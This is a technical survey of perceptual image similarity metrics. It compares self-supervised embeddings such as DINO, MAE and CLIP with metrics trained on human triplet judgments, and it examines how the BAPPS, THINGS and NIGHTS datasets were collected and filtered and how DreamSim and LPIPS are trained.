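# Image similarity metrics trained on human triplet judgments, and how they differ from self-supervised embeddings

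## Background: measuring how alike two images look

An image similarity metric is a function that scores how alike two images are. Engineers use these metrics to search photo collections, to check how much compression damages a picture, and to judge how close a computer-generated image comes to its target. A perceptual metric should also rank pairs of images by likeness in the same order people do. Most current metrics start from a large pretrained neural network, called the backbone. Some researchers use the backbone's distances directly, while others first train it further on choices people made about images, which produces a human-aligned model.

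The oldest metrics compare pixels. Mean squared error, for example, averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways by the width of one slat makes this error very large, although few people would notice the change. SSIM, the structural similarity index of 2004, instead compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, and became a standard tool for judging compression and similar damage. In 2018 Richard Zhang and colleagues published LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). They found that distances between the internal activations of pretrained networks agreed with people better than the hand-built formulas did, across several architectures and training methods, and that further tuning on human choices improved the agreement. In *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues point out that LPIPS works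 at the level of patches and misses larger structure such as the layout of a scene. They also cite a finding that better vision networks make better perceptual metrics only up to a point, after which the two no longer improve together.

### Embeddings and cosine distance

An embedding is the list of numbers a network produces for an image, which researchers treat as a point in a space. The networks are mostly vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a vector, and mix information between the vectors over a dozen or more layers. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the entire image. Its final value usually serves as the embedding, and in a mid-sized network it has 768 numbers.

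Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings, seen from the origin of the space:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or cosine similarity. Suppose a network with only two outputs gives (3, 4) for a photograph of a sitting dog, (4, 3) for the same dog lying down, and (5, 0) for a horse. Each vector has length 5, so the denominator is 25 for every pair.

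| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sitting dog, lying dog | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| lying dog, horse | 20 + 0 = 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| sitting dog, horse | 15 + 0 = 15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Doubling every number in one embedding would not change the last two columns, because they depend only on direction. The size of a distance also means little by itself. One network may place all photographs within a narrow cone, so that 0.2 is a large distance, while another spreads them widely. One can therefore compare the order of the distances, rather than their sizes, between networks and between a network and a person.

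### What the backbones learn from

A self-supervised model learns from images without labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which learns by matching different views of the same image. DINO cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image and randomly distorts them by shifting their colours, blurring them or inverting their brightest pixels. Two copies of the network process the crops. The "student" receives all of them and the "teacher" only the large ones, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop predicts the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving every image the same output, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep them from becoming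 uniform or concentrating on one dimension.

DINOv2, by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), keeps this scheme and trains on 142 million images. The student must also predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, drops the matching. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide about 75 percent of the patches, pass the rest through the network, and have a small second network fill in the missing pixels. They train both networks to reduce the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values, then discard the second network.

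CLIP learns from captions, so it is not self-supervised in this sense. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network embeds the images and another embeds the texts. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions. OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of the same method.

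None of these objectives uses human judgments of how alike two images look. DINO's loss compares crops of a single image, so the distance between two different images is a by-product. DINOv2 adds a term that acts on different images, but it only pushes each image's embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch to spread the embeddings out, regardless of how alike the images look. MAE's loss has no term for distances between embeddings. CLIP places two images close together when similar captions suit them.

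Two models can give the same pair of images very different similarity scores. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) reports finding pairs in a large web dataset whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO, and others for which the reverse was true. CLIP gave high scores to images that showed the same type of object or contained the same written text, even when their styles differed, while DINO gave high scores to images with a similar visual appearance. At most one of the two scores for such a pair can match a person's judgment.

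### Why colour and layout may count for too little

The random distortions in DINO's training particularly affect how its embeddings represent colour and layout. If two crops differ in hue and training pulls their outputs together, the easiest solution is to leave hue out of the output. Similarly, a crop filled by a dog's head and a crop showing the whole dog in one corner should get similar outputs, which discourages encoding the dog's position or apparent size. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) explains that the distortions are meant to make embeddings insensitive to "style" and sensitive to content.

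In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the colour half of this argument. They trained the same small network with SimSiam, a matching method related to DINO, at several strengths of colour distortion. With stronger distortion, the embedding contained less information about the image's colours, and a simple classifier built on it was worse at telling flowers or foods apart. They changed only that setting, so the distortion is very probably the cause. When they added a side task, predicting how the colours and crop positions of two views differed, accuracy on the flower test rose from 59 to 72 percent.

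Larger models lose only part of their sensitivity to distortion. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) embedded 16 distorted versions of each of 100 images and averaged the cosine similarity between versions, which would be 1 for a completely insensitive model. A DINOv2 model with the usual training scored 0.69, and one trained on plain crops, with no colour distortion or rescaling, scored 0.56. Training on plain crops also gave nearly the same object recognition, with 83.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet against 84.4 percent for the usual training when both versions used 142 million images, so strong self-supervised models do not need colour distortion.

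The choice of layer for the embedding also matters. DINO's loss acts on the output of a small extra module, the projection head, but the embedding comes from the layer before it. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) describes a generator that produces images from the representation at either layer. The layer before the head still encoded the object's scale, the background colours and whether the picture was in colour. After the head, scale seemed to survive but the colour information did not. Caron and colleagues found object outlines in the attention maps of DINO's last layer, so the network also encodes layout, but cosine distance between class tokens does not use those maps.

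So an embedding may contain information about colour and layout but give it little weight in the distance between two images. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, describe the fault of existing models as improper weighting of attributes that the models do represent. On that view, training on human judgments would mostly give more weight to information the embedding already contains.

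Direct tests of colour give mixed results. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision transformers with a model of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 participants. Igali and Shamoi gave each network 330 standard colours, rendered as shaded spheres, and computed the cosine distance between every two embeddings. They then measured how closely the rank order of these distances matched the rank order of distances in the human colour model, a method called representational similarity analysis. MAE reached a correlation of 0.67, and the best of the other models, a DINOv2, reached 0.58. After they removed the part that ordinary colour distance explains, MAE's lead grew, to 0.47 against 0.28. This fits the argument, since MAE has to reproduce pixels and trains without colour distortion. However, the eleven models also differ in data, size and patch size,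 and Igali and Shamoi claim only an association.

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, compared more than 50 networks with people on the smallest colour differences that people can detect. Self-supervised models generally did best, and caption-trained models appeared at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, which weakens any simple claim that matching distorted crops leaves a model colour-blind. No model came close to the human thresholds. The best overlap was about 0.22, where 1 is perfect, but these scores need caution. Around each reference colour, the team sampled 500 colours, half of them inside the human threshold region, and compared that half with the 250 colours nearest to the reference in the model's embedding. A random 250 would score about 0.33 on this scale, so there seems to be an error in the measure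 or in its description.

### Asking people for choices

Asking people to rate the similarity of image pairs from 1 to 10 is a poor way to test a metric against human perception. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* that people find it hard to score pairs consistently. Two people may give the same pair a 6 and an 8, and one person's scale can drift as they see new images. Asking which of two images is more like a third avoids the need for a scale. Such comparisons also suit embeddings, whose distances are meaningful mainly for their order.

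Two formats for collecting human similarity judgments are common, and both use three images. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the person looks at a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate more similar to the reference. In the odd-one-out format, there is no reference, and the person picks the image least similar to the other two.

The toy distances above are enough to determine a model's answer in either format. In 2AFC with the sitting dog as the reference, the lying dog is at 0.04 and the horse at 0.40, so the model chooses the lying dog. With the horse as the reference, the lying dog is at 0.20 and the sitting dog at 0.40, so the model chooses the lying dog again. The distance between the two candidates is not used. An odd-one-out choice uses all three distances. The two dogs form the closest pair, so the horse is the odd one out. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues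 (2026) apply this rule in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, and Wang and colleagues use a graded version of it. They divide each pair's similarity by a constant, the temperature, and take the exponential. Each pair's share of the total is then the probability that the remaining image is the odd one out. At a temperature of 0.1, the toy similarities give the horse 81 percent, the sitting dog 16 and the lying dog 2. Because people also disagree, these probabilities can be compared with the split of their votes.

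A model's agreement rate is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human choice. Guessing gives 50 percent in 2AFC and 33 percent in the odd-one-out format, so raw rates from the two formats are not directly comparable.

Each choice carries little information, so researchers need many thousands of them. A person who picks the dog that is lying down doesn't reveal how close they came to picking the horse. Cosine distance also differs from human judgment in ways that no choice of question can fix. It is the same in both directions and never changes, whereas the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. Born and colleagues give an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When a picture of a deer was shown alongside them, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, but a model with fixed embeddings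 picked the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. Some of the disagreement between people and models may therefore come from representing each image as a fixed point, rather than from how the backbone learned.

### Low, middle and high levels

People can find images alike for different reasons, which researchers sort into three rough levels. Low-level similarity is likeness in pixels and texture, as when judging whether a blurred or a noisy copy of a photograph is closer to the original. Mid-level similarity is likeness in pose, layout, colour and number of objects, for example when all three images show a dog but only two of the dogs face left. High-level similarity is likeness in category or meaning, which Fu and colleagues illustrate by asking whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach.

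The boundaries between these levels are loose, and colour in particular can count as either low-level or mid-level. NIGHTS, the dataset behind the DreamSim metric, mainly covers mid-level similarity, while THINGS, a collection of everyday objects, mainly covers high-level similarity.

### Brain recordings

Besides people's choices, brain activity can also be used to measure how alike two images look. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal, so its source is hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic fields that accompany the same activity. It is just as fast and locates sources somewhat better, because the skull distorts magnetic fields less.

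Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of neurons. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes seconds to respond, so fMRI cannot show the order of events within a glance. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically two or three millimetres on a side. Each voxel's single value pools the activity of a great many neurons.

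Signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly at V1, an area at the back of the brain whose neurons respond to edges of a particular tilt at a particular spot in the field of view. The next areas, V2, V3 and V4, respond to larger parts of the view and to more complex features, including textures, curves and, especially in V4, colour. Beyond them, higher visual cortex has regions that respond strongly to entire categories, such as faces, bodies or places. This progression roughly parallels the one from low-level to high-level similarity.

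Researchers often use linear models to connect brain recordings with a network. In linear encoding, they predict the brain's response from the embedding. For each voxel, they fit one weight per number in the embedding so that the weighted sum approximates the response, then test the fit on held-out images. Linear decoding predicts the embedding from the recorded activity. The restriction to weighted sums matters because a flexible enough mapping could extract almost anything from almost any embedding, so its success would be weak evidence about the embedding.

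Representational similarity analysis, the method Igali and Shamoi applied to colours, also works on brain data. The researcher computes how different the brain's responses to each pair of images are, then correlates those differences with the network's distances for the same pairs. In its basic form the method has no fitting step, so an embedding that contains colour but gives it little weight can score badly. The same embedding can do well in linear encoding, where fitting can increase the weight on colour.

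## How the human judgments are collected

Most of the triplet judgments used to train or test similarity metrics come from three datasets. In BAPPS, people compare small damaged patches of photographs. In THINGS, they compare photographs of everyday objects. In NIGHTS, they compare computer-generated pictures that all show the same kind of thing. All three teams recruited paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The teams handled disagreements between workers differently, which affects what an agreement rate on each dataset means.

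### BAPPS: damaged patches

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, along with a dataset of human judgments called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). They cut a patch of 64 by 64 pixels out of a photograph, made two damaged copies, and asked people which copy was closer to the original. Each answer took about 3 seconds. They damaged the patches in 425 ways. Some were ordinary operations, such as adding noise, blurring, shifting the colours, warping or JPEG compression, used singly or two in a row. For others they used 96 small neural networks, whose outputs have flaws like those left by image-processing software. Part of the test set instead contains the output of real programs for enlarging images, sharpening video, inserting new video frames and colouring black-and-white pictures.

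Earlier datasets concentrated their judgments on a few images. TID2013, the largest, has about 500,000 judgments on 25 source images. Zhang and colleagues spread about 484,000 judgments over 187,700 triplets. They used image patches for three reasons. No practical number of judgments could cover much of the space of full-size images, and methods for generating images were already training on patches. A small patch also gives people less chance to judge by what the picture shows, so their answers should mostly reflect low-level similarity.

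Each training triplet received two votes and each test triplet five, and Zhang and colleagues kept the triplets on which people disagreed. To check the workers, they mixed in "sentinel" trials with an obvious answer, such as heavy noise against light noise. About 90 percent of the workers got at least 14 of the 15 sentinel trials right.

People often disagree about such patches. If a share *p* of the voters on a triplet chose one copy, Zhang and colleagues take *p*² + (1 − *p*)² as a person's expected score. This averages 73.9 percent over the six test sets, which is probably higher than the rate at which two people agree. Five votes can't split evenly, so a triplet on which people are evenly divided gets 60 percent from this formula on average, instead of 50. If the team put the raw vote shares into the formula, as their description suggests, correcting for this lowers the figure to about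 67 percent.

Because BAPPS includes the individual votes, others can analyse this disagreement. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2025), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, object to scoring a metric only on whether it picks the more popular copy, since a five-to-nothing vote then counts the same as three to two. They model the votes on a triplet as tosses of a weighted coin, whose weight depends on the metric's two distances, and calculate how probable the actual votes are. Many older datasets don't allow this analysis because they include only an average quality score for each image. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses BAPPS as its test of low-level similarity.

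### THINGS: the odd one out

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The task used one photograph of each of 1,854 objects, which were selected to represent the nameable things in American English.

There are 1.06 billion ways to pick three objects out of 1,854, so the choices cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets, and nearly all of those have a single vote. Pairs are covered much better, because each triplet contains three of them and there are only about 1.7 million. Any two objects appear together about eight times on average, each time with a different third object. Hebart and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because the third image sets a context for comparing the other two, and averaging over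 many contexts yields a similarity that doesn't depend on any particular one. They fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to the choices, and it predicted 64 percent of the choices they had held back. Many of its dimensions are easy to name, such as "plant-related" or "green".

One vote per triplet is not enough to tell whether people would disagree about it. Hebart and colleagues therefore collected repeated votes on separate sets of triplets and estimated that no model could predict more than about 68 percent of the choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They also showed some triplets to the same person twice, with 16 to 20 others in between, and got the same answer 86 percent of the time. They consider 86 percent an upper limit on consistency, since people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that much of the disagreement comes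 from differences between people, such as how they weigh colour and function, rather than from carelessness.

### NIGHTS, step by step

To capture mid-level similarity, Fu and colleagues needed images that share a category but differ in other ways. They generated them with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, using prompts of the form "An image of a [category]". The category names came from the labels of six public image datasets. About 55 percent were ImageNet labels, and the rest included flowers, dishes and scenes. Each triplet consisted of three images generated from the same prompt, with one as the reference and two as candidates. The team started with 100,000 triplets.

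Fu and colleagues showed each worker a reference image with a candidate on either side, in random order, and the instruction "Select whether Image A or B is more similar to the Reference." The instruction didn't say which aspect to compare. An assignment consisted of 2 practice triplets, 50 real ones and 10 sentinel trials, took about three minutes and paid 50 cents. In a sentinel trial, one candidate was the reference itself and the other came from an unrelated prompt. Someone clicking at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand times. About 20 percent of the participants missed at least one, and the researchers discarded all of their answers.

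The voting ran for ten rounds, and each round added one vote to every remaining triplet. A single valid vote that disagreed with the earlier ones removed the triplet. Votes from workers who had failed a sentinel trial did not count, so a triplet that received one advanced regardless. After the second round 81,096 triplets were left, after the fifth 43,904, and after the tenth 20,019. Because some votes did not count, the final triplets have about seven votes each rather than ten. Fu and colleagues divided them at random into 15,941 triplets for training, 1,958 for validation and 2,120 for testing.

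Fu and colleagues also discarded triplets with five or fewer votes. The total of 20,019 seems to include those triplets, because in the June 2023 version of the paper they count 1,824 test triplets with more than five votes, not 2,120.

The reported cost of the voting was $4,779.64, for 477,964 showings at one cent each. That count equals the sum of the triplets that survived each round, so it appears to leave out the votes that eliminated a triplet. Including those votes would bring the total closer to 558,000 showings, or about $5,580 at the same rate.

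| | BAPPS | THINGS | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | damaged 64 × 64 patches of photographs | one photograph of each of 1,854 objects | generated pictures, three from one prompt |
| Question | which copy is closer to the original? | which is the odd one out? | which candidate is more similar to the reference? |
| Triplets | 187,700 | about 4.7 million | 20,019 |
| Votes per triplet | 2 (training) or 5 (test) | mostly 1 | about 7 |
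| If people disagree | all votes stay | rarely visible | the triplet goes |

### Why the team wanted unanimous votes

Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that were "cognitively impenetrable", a term psychologists use for perception that a person's beliefs and intentions cannot change. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Similarity judgments, however, can easily depend on a person's intentions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether a person decides to go by colour or by shape. They worried that 2AFC answers in general might be "cognitively penetrable" in this way, and a metric trained on such answers would partly learn what people happened to decide to look at.

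Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that were automatic, stable over time and shared between observers, and they used unanimous votes to identify them. Unanimity is good evidence that a judgment is shared, but weaker evidence that it is automatic or stable. Seven people could all deliberately count the dogs in the pictures and reach the same answer. The workers had no time limit in the 2AFC task, although three minutes for 62 triplets leaves little room for deliberation. Testing stability would require asking the same person the same question twice, as Hebart and colleagues did for THINGS.

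Requiring unanimity also has a practical benefit. The metrics described so far give everyone the same answer for a given triplet. If people split evenly, either answer will be wrong for half of them, and training on that triplet mostly adds noise. Clean labels matter a lot when there are only about 16,000 triplets to train on.

### What the filter removes

Suppose a share *p* of all people would pick candidate A, and seven of them vote independently. The chance that all seven agree is

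$$p^7 + (1-p)^7$$

where the first term covers seven votes for A and the second seven votes for B. With *p* = 0.9 this is 0.478, and with *p* = 0.7 it is 0.083.

| Share of people who prefer A | Chance that seven votes are unanimous |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

The filter is therefore much stricter than requiring most people to agree. If nine in ten people would give the same answer on a triplet, it has about an even chance of being discarded. If seven in ten would, it is discarded more than nine times out of ten. The remaining labels nearly always match the majority's choice. At 70 percent agreement, for instance, a unanimous vote for the less popular candidate happens in about two of every ten thousand triplets.

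NIGHTS leaves out about 80 percent of the original triplets, including most of those on which people differ. The missing triplets probably involved some conflict between aspects. For example, if the reference is a red car facing left and the candidates are a red car facing right and a blue car facing left, some people will go by colour and others by direction, so the triplet will rarely get seven identical votes. The remaining triplets must mostly be ones in which one candidate is more similar in nearly every respect, or in which a single difference is so large that everyone goes by it. A network trained on them sees few examples of how to weigh colour against pose when the two are close to balance. Judgments about one named aspect at a time address part of this gap.

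The test triplets went through the same filter as the training triplets, so an agreement rate on NIGHTS measures how a model does on clear cases, and a high rate is weak evidence of how it does on disputed ones. The filter helps in one way when comparing self-supervised embeddings with people. If a model contradicts seven people out of seven, the disagreement is very unlikely to be a matter of taste, whereas it could be on a BAPPS triplet that split three to two.

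The number of triplets removed in each voting round also gives a rough idea of how much people agreed before and after filtering. The second round, in which most triplets could first receive a dissenting vote, removed 18,904 of 100,000, so two people disagreed on at least about 19 percent of the unfiltered triplets, and somewhat more allowing for votes that did not count. The tenth round removed 2,079 of the remaining 22,098, or 9.4 percent, although all of them had been unanimous until then. A new person would therefore probably match the final "unanimous" labels only a little more than 90 percent of the time, which is a better benchmark for a model on NIGHTS than 100 percent. A metric can exceed it without capturing similarity better than people do, because it only has to predict the group's choice, while a person's votes also reflect individual preferences.

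The share of triplets removed rose from 19 to 21 percent in the fourth round and from 14 to 20 percent in the seventh. If the voters had been alike throughout, the share should have fallen each round, because the more doubtful triplets tend to be removed early. The mix of workers, or the care they took, must have varied between rounds, so the consensus figures above are approximate.

In September 2024, Fu and colleagues released all 100,000 triplets, so anyone can now test a metric on the ones the filter removed. However, voting on each triplet stopped at the first valid dissent, so a discarded triplet has a run of matching votes and one against, often only two votes in all. This is a poor guide to how the public would split, and telling a 60 to 40 split from a 90 to 10 split would require more votes.

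### The same-or-different check

A separate experiment, a just-noticeable-difference test, checked whether the 2AFC choices reflect something less subjective. People judged whether two images were identical, a question with a correct answer. Two images that look alike should be easy to confuse at a glance. If the 2AFC choices reflect how alike images look, the candidate that people confuse with the reference should also be the one they choose as more similar.

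Fu and colleagues showed workers four images in a row, each for 500 milliseconds with a one-second gap between them. Workers then said whether the first and third images were identical, and whether the second and fourth were. Interleaving the two pairs stops people from comparing an image directly with its partner, and the fixed timing gives everyone the same short look. Each worker saw 48 pairs that differed and 24 that were identical. Three workers judged each pair, and the team used the majority answer. Workers called 20.4 percent of the differing pairs identical. The team kept the NIGHTS test triplets in which people had mistaken exactly one of the two candidates for the reference.

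The paper is inconsistent about how many triplets this left. The text and appendix of the December 2023 version give 411, but the table comparing NIGHTS with other datasets lists 411 images and 137 triplets. The larger number is more likely to be correct. The June version gave 608 triplets in all three places and listed 1,824 images in the table, which is three per triplet. At that ratio, 411 triplets would need 1,233 images, so it looks as if someone entered the new number of triplets as the number of images, then divided it by three to get the number of triplets. However, the reported payment is evidence for the smaller number. At $2 for 48 pairs, $156 buys about 3,700 answers, which is enough for three votes on each pair in about 620 triplets, not in the 1,824 that were eligible. Only the individual votes, which the team released with the unfiltered triplets, can settle the question. The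 difference affects how finely the test can rank metrics, because an agreement rate near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points with 411 triplets and about 7 with 137.

Metrics that agreed more often with the 2AFC choices also agreed more often with the same-or-different answers, and Fu and colleagues conclude that both tests capture a general sense of similarity. Zhang and colleagues had found the same for BAPPS, where the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93 across metrics. This support is indirect, because the two tests could rank metrics alike even if people's answers in them differed on a fair number of triplets. The same-or-different test for NIGHTS also uses only triplets that had already passed the filter and in which one candidate could be mistaken for the reference, and these should be among the easiest.

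Same-or-different answers also contain errors. In the BAPPS version, people saw each patch for one second, with a quarter of a second in between. Of every 40 sentinel trials, 32 showed identical patches and 8 included a patch with heavy noise. People answered "same" on 70.4 percent of these trials instead of the correct 80 percent, so they must have called at least 12 percent of the identical pairs different. The NIGHTS task was harder because workers had to remember four images instead of two, so some of the 20.4 percent may reflect memory lapses rather than images that looked the same.

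### Who answered, and about which pictures

More is known about the participants for THINGS than about the workers for BAPPS and NIGHTS. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports 6,619 women and 4,400 men, with an average age of 36.7, although 5,170 of the 12,340 participants gave no age. For BAPPS and NIGHTS, the researchers mainly describe the payment and the attention checks. Paid online workers are a convenience sample, not a random one, so if older people or people in other countries weigh colour or layout differently, readers could not tell from these datasets. The problem is worse for NIGHTS because the researchers removed every triplet with a dissenting vote, which would discard evidence of a minority who judge differently.

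The researchers did not control the workers' screens either. Zhang and colleagues accept this, citing earlier work on Mechanical Turk that reproduced many laboratory findings about perception. A dim or badly calibrated screen can change a judgment about a slight shift in colour, but it is unlikely to change a judgment about which way a dog faces. This weakness should matter more for BAPPS than for NIGHTS or THINGS.

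Stable Diffusion v1.4 often produced malformed people, so Fu and colleagues left categories such as "man" and "baby" out of NIGHTS. Human faces appear in fewer than 0.5 percent of the images, typically because a category such as "lab coat" or "bonnet" led the model to generate a person. People are unusually sensitive to small differences between faces, but a metric trained on NIGHTS can learn almost nothing about this from the votes. The test set has equally few faces, so failing on them would barely lower the score.

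All of the images also came from one generator, Stable Diffusion, and one form of prompt. Any biases in how it composes, lights or colours a scene are present in all three images of a triplet, and in both the training and test sets. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may inherit the generator's biases. Because some of the backbones had trained only on ImageNet images, they also checked whether the choice of categories mattered by splitting the test set into triplets with ImageNet labels and triplets with other labels. Metrics that did well on one group did almost equally well on the other, with a squared correlation of 0.99. But Stable Diffusion generated the images in both groups, so the comparison could not show whether the metrics' agreement with people carries over to photographs.

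## How judgments are turned into a metric

A triplet judgment shows which of two distances should be smaller. Researchers build a metric from thousands of such judgments by defining a loss, a number that rises when a model's distances contradict people's choices, and adjusting the model to lower it. Methods differ mainly in the loss formula and in how much of the backbone they change during training.

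### DreamSim

Fu and colleagues built DreamSim from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, three of the backbones that agreed best with human judgments on NIGHTS before any tuning. DreamSim concatenates the three backbones' outputs for an image into one embedding, with 768 numbers from DINO and 512 each from CLIP and OpenCLIP. If the three parts have equal norms, the cosine distance between two concatenated embeddings is the average of the three separate distances. Otherwise the backbone with the largest norms has the most influence on the distance.

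In a NIGHTS triplet, call the two candidates image 0 and image 1. DreamSim computes the cosine distance $d_0$ between the reference and image 0, and $d_1$ between the reference and image 1. Training lowers the hinge loss

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (d_0 - d_1)\,y\bigr)$$

where $y$ is +1 if people chose image 1 and −1 if they chose image 0, and the margin $m$ is 0.05. Suppose $d_0$ is 0.30 and $d_1$ is 0.28. If people chose image 1, the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If they chose image 0, it is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

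If a model's distances favor image 1 by 0.02 and people also picked image 1, the loss is still 0.03 because the gap is smaller than the margin of 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.05 in favor of the image people picked, the loss is zero and the triplet stops affecting the training. All other triplets push the distances equally hard, whether the model is slightly or badly wrong. This suits NIGHTS, where the labels are unanimous and contain no information about how close a decision was. It also means that a DreamSim distance of 0.4 has no fixed meaning in human terms, since people judged only which image was closer and the researchers chose the margin.

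NIGHTS has 15,941 training triplets, while each backbone has about 86 million weights. Adjusting all of them risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Fu and colleagues therefore used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a transformer's weights belong to large matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

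$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. DreamSim uses a rank of 16, so $A$ is 16 × 768 and $B$ is 768 × 16, and together they contain 24,576 numbers. $A$ reduces the input to 16 numbers and $B$ expands these back to 768, so the correction can respond to only 16 directions in the input. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

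Fu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, training about 0.67 percent of each backbone's parameters. That is still roughly 580,000 trainable parameters per backbone, or 36 per training triplet, so LoRA alone does not rule out overfitting. They also used dropout, which switched off a random 30 percent of the correction's inputs at each step, and used the validation triplets to decide when to stop training. DreamSim trained for six passes through the data, each taking about half an hour on a single graphics card.

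LoRA did better than adjusting all the weights. In every comparison, it also beat a lighter method, a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units that takes the frozen embedding as input and adds a correction to it. For DINO alone, this add-on raised agreement on NIGHTS from 90.1 to 91.2 percent, while LoRA raised it to 94.6. The add-on can use only what the final embedding contains, whereas LoRA can change earlier layers, which may hold details that the network later drops. Some of what people respond to in NIGHTS may therefore be missing from DINO's final embedding, or hard to extract from it, rather than just underweighted. The add-on could also have done worse for another reason, such as overfitting.

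People can use the trained model like any other embedding. Fu and colleagues' software computes one vector per image, so a search engine can process a photo collection once and then compare only vectors. It scales each vector to length 1, which makes straight-line distance rank pairs in the same order as cosine distance. The team also released versions with a single adapted backbone, which run about three times as fast and agree with people slightly less often.

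### A loss for odd-one-out choices

The hinge loss above needs a reference image, which odd-one-out data lack. Most researchers instead train with the softmax rule, the graded odd-one-out rule from the background section. With $s_{12}$ for the similarity of images 1 and 2, and $\tau$ for the temperature, the rule is

$$p(\text{3 is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{12}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

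The table works this out for similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out | Probability at temperature 0.1 | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| images 1 and 2 | 0.8 | image 3 | 93.6% | 41.5% |
| images 1 and 3 | 0.5 | image 2 | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| images 2 and 3 | 0.4 | image 1 | 1.7% | 27.8% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picked image 3, the loss is 0.07 at the low temperature and 0.88 at the high one. If the person picked image 2, it is 3.07 and 1.18, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss at a low temperature. The temperature also limits how high the probability can be. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the highest possible probability is 79 percent. Researchers avoid this limit by lowering the temperature or by using the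 dot product, which is unbounded.

Unlike the hinge loss, this loss never reaches zero, so even triplets the model gets right continue to affect training. It can also use split votes. Wang and colleagues compare the model's three probabilities with the share of annotators who picked each image. If three of five people picked image 3 and two picked image 2, the loss is lowest when the model gives those images probabilities of 60 and 40 percent.

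### Weighting features and fitting dimensions

Training can also keep the backbone fixed and learn only how much weight to give each of its features. LPIPS, the patch metric from Zhang and colleagues, works this way in its standard form. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a vector with one number per channel. Each channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS scales every vector to length 1, subtracts one patch's vectors from the other's, and multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight. It then squares and adds up the results, averages them over positions, and sums over five layers. In the version built on the VGG network, these layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, so LPIPS learns only 1,472 weights from the BAPPS votes.

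*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) applies the same idea to judgments about whole images. It keeps a deep network's features fixed and learns a weight for each one to minimize the squared error between the weighted similarities and people's judgments. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

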